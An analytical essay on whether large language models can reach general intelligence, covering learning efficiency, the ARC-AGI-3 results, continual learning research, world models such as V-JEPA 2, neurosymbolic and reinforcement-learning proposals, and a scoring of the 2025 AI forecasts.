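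These ratios are unfair in several ways. By 16, a teenager has spent about 93,000 waking hours learning how objects and people move. If all of that counts as training, Waymo's fleet has had about 70 times as much experience and Tesla's about 3,600 times as much. Patel puts the remaining gap at 1,000 to 10,000 times or more. Much of the fleet mileage is also uneventful, and the companies don't train on all of it. But Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles that the fleet mileage leaves out.

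The two learners must also meet different standards. A teenager can pass a driving test without ever having seen a child run into the road, but a robotaxi company needs its cars to handle this every time. The car's neural network also has to fit on an onboard computer and respond immediately, which limits its size, and smaller networks generally need more data.

Even so, no one can yet train a general learning system on 16 years of video, games and books and then teach it to drive in 20 hours. If they could, that would have been an attractive alternative to collecting billions of miles of driving. The teenager's head start explains much of the raw ratio, but giving a machine a similar one is part of the problem.

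Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 100,000 to a million times as many. *AI Learning Efficiency* reaches a similar conclusion about small children. Even at an implausibly high 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, a child would hear only 105 million words by the age of four.

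There are three common objections to this comparison:

- Evolution may have done the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution could still have supplied good learning rules and drives, which need far less space.
- People also learn from sight, sound and touch. Counting these, Patel's estimate rises to between tens and hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, so most of that data can't be essential.
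- The brain may simply be bigger, with around 100 trillion connections. But the scaling formula from 2022 allows only a limited trade between size and data. By Patel's calculation, an infinitely large network could match a well-balanced model's loss with about a tenth of the data. For Chinchilla itself, the published constants give a saving of only about fourfold.

The last reply applies to current training recipes, so a better one could change the trade-off. Patel's own evidence suggests that this has been happening slowly. In a study of public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026, Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering text and generating synthetic text.

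People learn more slowly when they can't use what they already know. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues disguised the ladders, keys and monsters of a simple game. Players took more than 20 minutes to finish the disguised version, compared with under two minutes for the original. A trained language model also brings a great deal of knowledge to a new task, so it is fairer to judge it by how quickly it learns something unfamiliar.

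### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for learning from experience after training. It puts an agent into small, turn-based games built from abstract shapes, without giving it any rules, instructions or goal. The agent has to press buttons, see what changes, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the agent learned in earlier ones.

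The score measures efficiency as well as success. Under the scoring rule at launch, a level's score is calculated by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the agent's number and squaring the result, capped at 100%. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25% and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. ARC Prize set the difficulty by testing people, who can solve every game.

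The benchmark came out in March 2026, and the first scores were very low. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. Because of the squaring, an agent can solve some levels clumsily and still score this low. But the results were still strikingly poor for models that were already solving open problems in mathematics.

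Part of the trouble was memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high with two settings turned on. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and the other condensed a long history instead of cutting it off. With both on, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

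In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared the two kinds of memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other setup, called a provider adapter, it also keeps its internal reasoning state. The latest figures, from December, are in Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
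| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that it took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize observed that the model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. In the standard setup, maximum effort cost about $26,000, compared with $48,000 for medium effort, because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned more.

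These results are the best evidence for the reply that in-context learning may be enough. In under a year, language models with fixed weights went from almost complete failure to learning new games more efficiently than most people. The gap between the two columns is also a rough measure of how much is lost by relying on notes. Faisal reports that a winning paper in ARC Prize's competition describes another remedy, giving the model a record of everything it had seen and done and letting it search that record with code.

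The games are very different from most jobs, though. ARC Prize cautions that its closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. An agent gets immediate, reliable feedback on each move, and a game is short enough for its history to fit in the context. Developers can also practise on the public games, so the format was more familiar in September than in March.

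This kind of learning still failed on some tasks in a robot test from November. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes nine language models that controlled a simulated humanoid by writing code. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before being tested in rearranged rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts, including all those at a toy piano. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

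Grasping was the persistent problem. That fits Patel's saxophone example, since closing fingers around a shirt is hard to learn from written advice. But five practice runs is very few, and the controls may have caused some of the failures. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from 5 of 10 attempts to 10 of 10, without any change to the model.

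### Putting experience into the weights

If notes and contexts can't hold a skill, the remaining option is to update the weights during use. Some start-ups are trying to turn this into a product. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin of Engram says that understanding new contexts is more of a bottleneck than raw intelligence, and that the company wants to build a user's context deeply into the weights. Sequoia is a venture capital firm, so this is partly a sales pitch, but Lin's earlier research measured the central difficulty.

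In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught new facts to a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, then retested it on general-knowledge questions it had been able to answer. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary training and by 71% after LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. With their own method, the score fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. This method gives the model a large set of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any token, and updates only the slots that the new facts use much more than ordinary text does.

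In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own training material. The 7-billion-parameter model read a passage, wrote out its implications and trained on them, then answered questions without seeing the passage again. It got 33% right before this training and about the same after training on the passage alone. After reinforcement learning to make the material it wrote more useful, it got 47%. But accuracy on earlier passages declined as the updates accumulated, and testing each candidate piece of material took 30 to 45 seconds, which would be very slow across millions of conversations.

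*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) treats a long document as training data. The model keeps adjusting some of its weights as it reads, so the compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. A 3-billion-parameter version predicted long texts about as well as a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens, but it was much worse at finding one exact detail in the text. Patel wants this kind of compression, and losing exact details is an expected drawback of it.

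*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al., January 2026) describes a method that reduces forgetting by training a model on answers close to what it would have written anyway. The method shows the model a worked example, then trains it to answer the same way without seeing the example. A single model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

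These methods make catastrophic forgetting look more like an engineering problem than a fundamental limit. But retaining a few skills or several hundred facts is very different from retaining what a system would learn in a year of work. Updates can also be useful without lasting. Faisal credits test-time adaptation, in which a system often trains briefly on the material from a single task, with some of the progress in planning, memory and exploration in ARC Prize's 2026 results. The system can discard the altered copy of the model afterwards, so forgetting does no harm, but it also gains nothing for the next task.

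Transformer quotes Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With a few weeks of the year left, no leading laboratory has released a general model that keeps updating its weights to learn as it works. Douglas can claim to be right only if very good learning within a context counts as continual learning.

### Why Patel changed position

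In December 2025 Patel considered another counterargument, that laboratories only needed to train an AI to be an excellent AI researcher, which would then discover how to make machines learn like people. He found this "super implausible" because he doubted that a system without a child's learning abilities could solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century.

By November 2026, the mathematics results had changed Patel's answer, and he now expects automated research to produce the general ability that today's models lack. Models had solved a Millennium Prize problem even though, as far as anyone could tell, they couldn't ask deep questions or found new fields. Patel thinks AI research suits them even better, because mathematicians want concepts that help people understand, whereas a laboratory mainly wants a recipe that lowers the loss or raises a score. An agent can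 find such a recipe by combining known ideas and testing them persistently. His example is the transformer, since many researchers had already worked on attention, its main ingredient, before the 2017 paper.

Patel maintained his claim that models learn badly. In his reply to critics later that month, he said that current AIs are worse than people at almost everything and still lack basic learning abilities. He has dropped only the inference that models that learn badly can't help invent ones that learn well. That inference was always the weakest part of the argument, because a researcher can discover how to create an ability without having it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* takes a similar view, that poor sample efficiency would slow AI-driven research without stopping it.

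The new argument depends on measuring progress towards better learning. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in AI research is turning a vague aim into a metric that a system can't game. Patel replied that good metrics already exist, including how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3 measures something very close to that, and GPT-6 Astra had nearly reached the maximum score two months earlier. Patel still says that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job, which is a good reason to take Wu's objection seriously.

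## What would a different approach consist of?

Patel expects language models to help discover whatever they lack. Several researchers think they know what is missing, or at least where to look. Yann LeCun wants systems that learn how the physical world works by watching it. Richard Sutton and David Silver want systems that learn from the results of their own actions. Gary Marcus and François Chollet want to combine neural networks with programs that follow exact rules. Ilya Sutskever thinks the field needs a new idea about learning.

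### LeCun's world models

LeCun thinks language models can't foresee what an action will do in the physical world. When he left Meta, he said he wanted systems that understand that world, remember, reason and plan complex sequences of actions (Fortune, 2025). His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive said that it starts with fundamental research and won't have a product in three months (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*).

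Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), which predates the company, describes the design's six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how that state will change. A cost module scores how bad each predicted state would be, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest expected cost. A short-term memory keeps track of the current and predicted states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task. Part of the cost, such as a penalty for damaging the robot, is hard-wired, so training can't remove it. Meta AI acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to train the configurator.

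Most of the work since then has gone into the world model. The obvious way to build one is to train a network to predict every pixel in the next frame of a video. A driver needs to know where the other cars will be, but a network trained this way uses much of its capacity to predict details the driver doesn't need, such as the position of each leaf on the roadside trees.

A joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a code for a future scene, which is a long list of numbers, rather than the scene's pixels. A network called the encoder turns the present scene into one code and the scene a moment later into another. A second network, the predictor, predicts the later code from the earlier one. Training reduces the difference between the predicted code and the real one. The encoder can therefore lower the error by leaving out unpredictable details, such as the leaves, while keeping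 the cars.

If the encoder gave every scene the same code, the predictor would always be right but would learn nothing. JEPA researchers have several ways to prevent this, such as penalising the encoder when its codes for different scenes are too alike.

### A robot arm that searches for its next move

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied the method at scale while LeCun was still at Meta. They trained an encoder with a billion parameters on over a million hours of internet video, hiding patches of each clip and having the network predict their codes. Training on video alone doesn't teach a model what its own actions do, so they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video paired with a record of the arm's movements. This predictor takes the code of the current camera image and a possible action, and predicts the code of the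 resulting image.

To make the arm do something, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The system encodes the picture and looks for the action a that makes this distance smallest:

distance(a) = | predicted code after a − code of the goal |

Suppose each code had only two numbers, and the goal's code was (5, 2). If the predictor expects one action to lead to (2, 2) and another to lead to (1, 3), the distances are 3 and 5, so the system prefers the first. It starts with 800 random actions, keeps those predicted to come closest to the goal, draws 800 more that resemble them, and does this ten times. The arm carries out the best action found, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

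Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
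| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The system did better at picking up and placing the box than at merely grasping it, which suggests that the exact percentages depend a lot on the set-up. But its advantage over Octo is large, even though Octo's developers trained it on over a million robot recordings, compared with 23,000 for V-JEPA 2's predictor.

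Predicting codes is also faster than predicting video. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose an action, while Cosmos, which predicts video, took four minutes. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, calls this a 15-fold advantage. V-JEPA 2 also compared ten times as many candidate actions in that time, so it was about 150 times as fast per candidate. The survey also notes a drawback, which is that people cannot tell what the model predicts by looking at a code. PAN 2, a world model from Abu Dhabi, also predicts changes in an internal code but then reconstructs the result as video, so that people can compare its predictions with what happens (WAM, *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events*, 2026).

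V-JEPA 2 did very little planning in these tests. In the comparison with Cosmos, it planned only one action ahead, a movement of at most 13 centimetres. To pick up and place an object, it needed two extra pictures from the researchers, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The researchers therefore chose the intermediate states, which is most of what planning involves. They also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked.

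### Sub-goals without a person

LeCun proposes a stack of joint embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), in which higher levels would predict further ahead and in less detail. Meta AI illustrates why with a cook making crêpes. An observer can't predict the cook's hand movements more than a moment ahead, but can safely predict that the cook will mix the batter before frying it.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) built such a stack. The top level searches for a rough route to the goal. The first state along that route becomes the goal of the level below, and so on down to the lowest level, which controls a robot's joints. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze. The higher levels retained information about the robot's position but not its legs, although nobody had specified which mattered. A three-level stack succeeded 73% of the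 time, compared with 18% for a single-level planner, and used less computing power. Adding a fourth level lowered the success rate to 63%.

This is progress on V-JEPA 2's main weakness, though the mazes are small and simulated. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) points out that a bad sub-goal at one level can misdirect every level below it.

When Zhang and colleagues moved to recordings of real robots, the method at first failed completely. The room and lighting differ between recordings but stay constant within each one, which makes them very easy to predict, so the encoder kept information about the room and left out the robot. The researchers fixed this by adding a training task, which was to infer the action taken between two successive codes. They then compared the system's plans with what human operators had done, and the stack did better than a single level. They have not yet run the system on a physical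 robot.

That failure matters for the whole programme because the predictable details are not always the important ones. The designers of the robot arm system knew that actions mattered and could add a task to preserve them. In an unfamiliar field, nobody may know in advance which details the code must keep.

For world models to overtake language models, the codes would have to keep such details without a designer's help, and the stack would have to work for goals much less concrete than reaching a place in a maze. Transformer gives "launch in a new market" as an example of a goal that people divide into steps and sub-steps. Supporters hope the same machinery will handle cause and effect there too, but nobody has shown this yet. The method would also have to improve a great deal with scale. In V-JEPA 2, more data, a bigger network, longer training and higher resolution together raised average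 accuracy on six recognition tests from 84.2% to 88.2%. This is a respectable gain, but it is weak evidence of how much better such a system would plan.

### How much has a four-year-old seen?

LeCun often supports his case with a calculation about data. In the version that 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reports, a large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

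16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

A small child has seen roughly as much data as the largest language models were trained on. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The multiplication is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed rate. LeCun used 20 megabytes a second in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, which put the child about 50 times ahead of the models of the time. A forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, checked this rate and found an estimate of about two megabytes a second for both eyes. A neuroscience paper, *The restless brain*, gives a much lower figure for the optic nerve and an even lower one for the layer of the visual cortex where the signal arrives.

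| Where the signal is | Rate | Total over 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Light falling on the retina | 10 billion bits a second | 72,000 terabytes |
| Optic nerve, LeCun in 2024 | 20 megabytes a second | 1,150 terabytes |
| Optic nerve, LeCun's lower figure | 2 megabytes a second | 115 terabytes |
| Optic nerve, *The restless brain* | 1 million bits a second | 7 terabytes |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 bits a second | 0.07 terabytes |

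With the last figure, the model has read about a thousand times as much as the child has seen.

Raw volume is a poor measure of what there is to learn. A child who stares at a white wall for an hour receives as many bytes as one who watches someone cook. Text is redundant too, though much less so. Chinchilla's loss of 2.8 bits per token means that only about an eighth of LeCun's three bytes per token was new information to that model. LeCun's answer, as summarised in Le's notes in *Model Distillation* (2025), is that a system that learns by predicting one part of its input from another needs redundancy, since nothing can be learned from pure noise. This is correct, but it means the comparison should be about structure rather than bytes, and nobody has a good measure of structure.

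V-JEPA 2 provides a more direct test. It trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake, and still failed to grasp a box in three attempts out of four. Children also choose where to look, and they touch, drop and chew things, so they get a different kind of data. Patel pointed out that people born blind manage without any visual data. The leading language models no longer train only on text, so LeCun's conclusion could be true without ruling them out.

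### Learning from the agent's own experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that a system that learns from human data will struggle to get far beyond what people already know. They want agents that learn over months or years from a continuous stream of their own actions and the results. The reward would come from effects in the world. A health assistant, for instance, would learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate rather than from a rater's opinion of its advice.

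Silver led the DeepMind work that best supports this. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

An agent on a long project can't wait for the final result before it learns anything. Sutton's best-known contribution, temporal difference learning, addresses this. The agent keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward to expect from each situation, and after every step it computes an error:

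error = r + V(new situation) − V(old situation)

Here r is any reward it has just received. Suppose a chess program puts its chance of winning at 50%, then captures a bishop and raises the estimate to 65%. The game isn't over, so r is zero and the error is +0.15. The program becomes more likely to make that capture in similar positions, and it raises its estimate for the position before the capture. Transformer notes that Sutton and Andrew Barto described this mathematically in the 1980s, years before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm. The method that trained the billing agent was much cruder, because it gave every token in a successful attempt the same credit.

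Years before Ord, LeCun objected that rewards contain too little information. In his slides, LeCun (2022) estimated that reinforcement learning provides a few bits for some samples, while predicting video provides millions of bits per sample. Sutton replied in his interview with Patel that an agent should learn a model of the world from everything it senses, not only from reward. Both want a learned world model and lasting learning from new experience, but LeCun would start with observation and use as little trial and error as possible.

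This approach would overtake language models only if starting from human text were a handicap in general, as starting from human games was in Go. There is little evidence of that yet. AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton cite as an early success, began with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. DeepSeek's R1 Zero learned to reason without worked examples, but it started from a base model already trained on much of the internet. Learning from scratch is also unusually easy in Go, since a program can play millions of games at no risk. An agent can't learn medicine by treating millions of patients at random, so it needs either a very good simulator or a sensible starting point, and human text is the best starting point anyone has found.

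### Adding programs that follow rules

A symbolic program applies fixed rules to explicit symbols. A calculator, for example, adds two numbers correctly whether or not anyone has added them before. A neural network learns from examples and is usually less reliable on cases unlike them. Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs to combine the two in what researchers call neurosymbolic systems. He thinks current systems lack reliability and an explicit record of facts that they can look up and reason about.

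Marcus calls the gains coding agents get from interpreters, verification and harnesses "yet another vindication of neurosymbolic AI." The billing agent is neurosymbolic in that a language model proposed the repairs and ordinary programs ran the tests.

Calling coding agents hybrids is fair, then, but it weakens part of Marcus's larger argument. If a language model with a Python interpreter is already neurosymbolic, then the leading laboratories are already building what he recommends, and no change of direction is needed. The two components also contribute unequally. The interpreter is much the same as it was 20 years ago, while the network that determines what it runs has improved enormously.

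Mathematics offers a partial test of whether neural networks need symbolic tools. In 2024, DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which relied on formal proof and symbolic deduction and took up to three days on some problems. A year later, models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit and without a proof checker. So the symbolic tools had helped, but stronger networks could do without them, at least at that level. Such tools became indispensable again for the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody can check 17 million lines by reading them.

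Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and thinks deep learning needs far too many examples. He proposes program synthesis, in which the system searches for a short program that explains the few examples it has. For an ARC puzzle, the program must turn every sample input into the matching output.

The difficulty is the size of the search. With 100 basic operations and programs ten steps long, there are 100^10, or 10^20, possible programs. If a neural network can narrow the choice to three plausible operations at each step, 3^10, or about 59,000, programs remain, and a computer can test them all to find out which ones work.

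Versions of this have worked well. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that fitted the examples. This solved about half of a public set of ARC puzzles, while GPT-4o scored about 5% on similar puzzles when it answered directly. o3 later did better still, and Chollet suggested that it was also searching for programs, but in written reasoning instead of code. If so, developers had again arrived at something like the alternative approach by training a language model.

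Program synthesis needs a task that a fairly short program can capture and examples that can expose an incorrect program. Puzzles, games and much of science meet these conditions. Deciding which take of an interview to use in a video probably doesn't. Marcus warns that formal verification may reach its limits on less formal problems. The proposals can also be combined. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) adds a symbolic component to a JEPA predictor for robots, and criticizes earlier systems for lacking an explicit way to verify that the robot has reached each sub-goal.

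### Sutskever's missing idea

Sutskever helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. He calls the years up to 2020 an age of research and the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Transformer quotes him as saying that it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said today's models are like the first student but even more specialised, because their developers train them on every competition problem there is. This would explain how a model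 can excel at a test but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

He told Patel that he had opinions about how to fix this but didn't share them, saying that companies no longer discuss all such ideas freely. He did discuss value functions, the estimates that temporal difference learning relies on, and suggested that emotions do a similar job in people. His example was a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and remained articulate and good at puzzles but took hours to decide which socks to wear.

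Because the method is secret, only the diagnosis can be evaluated. It fits the poor scores on research judgment and the failures at laundry. It fits less well with the sixteenfold rise on the Remote Labor Index, or with the fact that GPT-6 Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than most people.

Sutskever is right about what comes next only if poor generalisation is a flaw in the method that more varied training can't fix, and a small company finds the fix before the large laboratories do. His historical argument partly supports the second condition, because the work behind AlexNet and the transformer needed very little computing power by the standards of its time. But the large laboratories never stopped doing research. OpenAI credits its 2026 gains partly to long-term research, and still calls the result a language model.

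### Could language models fill the gaps anyway?

The opposing view is that language models don't need to be replaced. On this view, language models with better memory, more tools and more reinforcement learning would be enough, or would at least reach general agentic intelligence before the alternatives are ready, as Transformer suggests they may. Developers of language models have an answer for each ability that critics consider missing.

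| Missing ability | Proposal that addresses it | Proposed remedy | What language models use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the physical world | LeCun | Predict codes of video | Images and video in training |
| Planning physical actions far ahead | LeCun | A stack of predictors that set sub-goals | Plans written in words or code |
| Lasting learning from experience | Sutton and Silver; also LeCun | Learning that never stops | Long contexts, notes, retraining |
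| Exact and reliable reasoning | Marcus | Symbolic rules and stored facts | Interpreters and proof checkers |
| Learning a skill from few examples | Chollet | Search for short programs | Learning within the context |
| Generalising as well as people do | Sutskever | Undisclosed | Training on more varied tasks |

Some of the substitutes in the last column are clumsy, but they only have to work well enough, and they have a strong record. Critics have repeatedly named abilities that language models lacked, such as solving ARC puzzles or planning in Blocksworld, and systems built on the same approach gained them within a few years.

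Language models can also be combined with the alternatives. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model with eight billion parameters, and the combination answered questions about video better than other models of that size. In robotics, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 builds on a model trained on images and text, and in 2025 it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. A working world model may therefore become a component of a system built around a language model, much as the Python interpreter did. To overtake language models, an alternative has to outperform the combined system, not just a language model alone.

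The view that language models are enough is weakest on lasting experience. It holds only if the experience a job requires can fit into notes and context windows, or if developers can train the model for that job in advance. A company could test this by giving one agent a poorly documented job for six months and comparing its performance in the first and last months.

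## If a new approach is needed, when might it arrive?

A new approach may not be far off, even though researchers have tried most of the alternatives to language models only on fairly small problems, such as simulated mazes. The breakthrough could come from something other than these alternatives, and recent forecasts based on what AI couldn't do have mostly turned out wrong.

### How the forecasts of 2025 turned out

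Thane Ruthenis made unusually specific predictions in *A Bear Case* in March 2025, and most of them are now old enough to score.

| Prediction | What has happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 will be a smaller step than GPT-4.5 was | OpenAI's base models barely improved before 2026, but GPT-5 reasoned much better than GPT-4.5 | Half right |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring only subtle improvements | GPT-6 solved famous open problems | Wrong |
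| AI will probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025 | The best models solved about 40% of the main set | Too optimistic |
| Longer chains of thought will not lead to mathematics being solved | AI resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months | Mostly wrong |
| Reinforcement learning will not carry over much to fields where checking is hard | The best score on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, but research judgment hardly improved | Partly wrong |
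| Agents will stay poor at long, complex tasks | METR's 50% time horizon rose from 40 minutes for o1 to about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong |
| Reports of AI making discoveries by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | A proof checker confirmed the most important result | Wrong |
| Language models will raise productivity mostly as tools | True so far | Right |
| A different approach will produce AGI, probably in the 2030s | | Too early to say |

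Ruthenis's predictions were most accurate about how people would use the models and least accurate about what the models would be able to do. Even at Anthropic, AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But the models have become much better at the kind of messy task that Ruthenis expected them to fail at. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

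The score for GPT-6 needs qualifying because Ruthenis pictured GPT-6 as a model that OpenAI might train by 2029 with about 10,000 times as much computing power, and the real one isn't quite that model. Still, it is hard to see why a much larger model would have done worse.

The same predictions looked far better at the end of 2025, though most of the evidence for them was out of date within a year. GPT-5 had disappointed many people, the loss of OpenAI's base models had been almost flat for nearly three years, and agents failed at nearly all freelance projects. Ruthenis had expected rival views to lose their remaining credibility by then, and it was reasonable to think they were losing it.

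Ruthenis's forecast made an exception in case mathematics was solved, and whether it applies depends on what "solved" means. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians in July. Even those who thought AI might surpass them at every mathematical task disliked the word "solved", because answering open questions is only one reason people do mathematics. OpenAI's model also got results on only about 9% of the problems it attempted in October. So mathematics isn't solved, and the exception doesn't strictly apply. But long chains of thought have taken models so much further than Ruthenis expected that the rest of the forecast deserves less weight too.

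A second sceptical forecast, Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027*, has a year left to run. It distinguishes shallow thinking, which includes recall and any amount of step-by-step logic, from deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes useful new connections. Lunt expected language models to remain terrible at deep thinking, and so to produce no important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027 except by accident. That prediction has already failed, unless solving the Navier–Stokes problem took only shallow thinking. Some of Lunt's other predictions are doing well, including that agents would stay on task for much longer and beat many games they had never played, and that nobody would be able to buy a car that never needs a driver.

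### The optimists missed too

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He has since said that this happened at Anthropic and that people read too much into the prediction, but thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, calls it "clearly wrong". That judgment is fair, because in June 2026, nine months after the deadline, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged, and few companies use AI as heavily. Amodei was right that AI would write much more of the code, but he expected it much too soon.

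*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, had AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027. That date hasn't arrived, but the scenario also described how much AI would speed up research before then, and thezvi considers the speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of that schedule. The forecasters had since lost some confidence in their dates, but Shapira's *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027* lists a recent update in which they returned their forecast to 2027.

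These few prominent forecasts are not a representative sample, but they erred in different ways. Amodei expected a real development too soon, while Ruthenis and Lunt ruled out things that happened within two years.

Many AI researchers shared the sceptics' view. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up language models was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. Stuart Russell, who helped organise the report, said that gains since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". He also argued that these neural networks have to be enormous and need enormous amounts of data because they represent concepts piecemeal, with gaps. As an example, he said that ordinary people can beat "superhuman" Go programs.

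The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Some respondents cited GPT-5's failure to appear, but it was released that August. The question was also about scaling up, not about language models with reinforcement learning, tools and memory. And a majority against one method doesn't imply any date for its replacement.

### An estimate that assumes the sceptics are right

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to supply a date in May 2026. He accepted for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, and estimated how long the field would wait for another idea as important as the transformer. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last such breakthrough was a years ago, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

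P(wait > t) = a / (a + t)

The formula assumes only that the present is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The remaining wait is longer than t exactly when that share is smaller than a/(a + t), which has probability a/(a + t).

The transformer appeared nine years ago, in 2017. The chance of waiting more than nine further years is 9/18, or 50%, so the median date for a breakthrough is 2035. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, so there is a 25% chance of one by 2029. If the next idea has to be as important as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years and there is a 25% chance that it arrives within about five.

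Alexander points out that people who think language models are enough also expect to wait about three to five years for AGI. The need for a new idea would therefore be a poor reason to assume AGI is far off, even if the sceptics were right about everything else.

### Which breakthroughs count?

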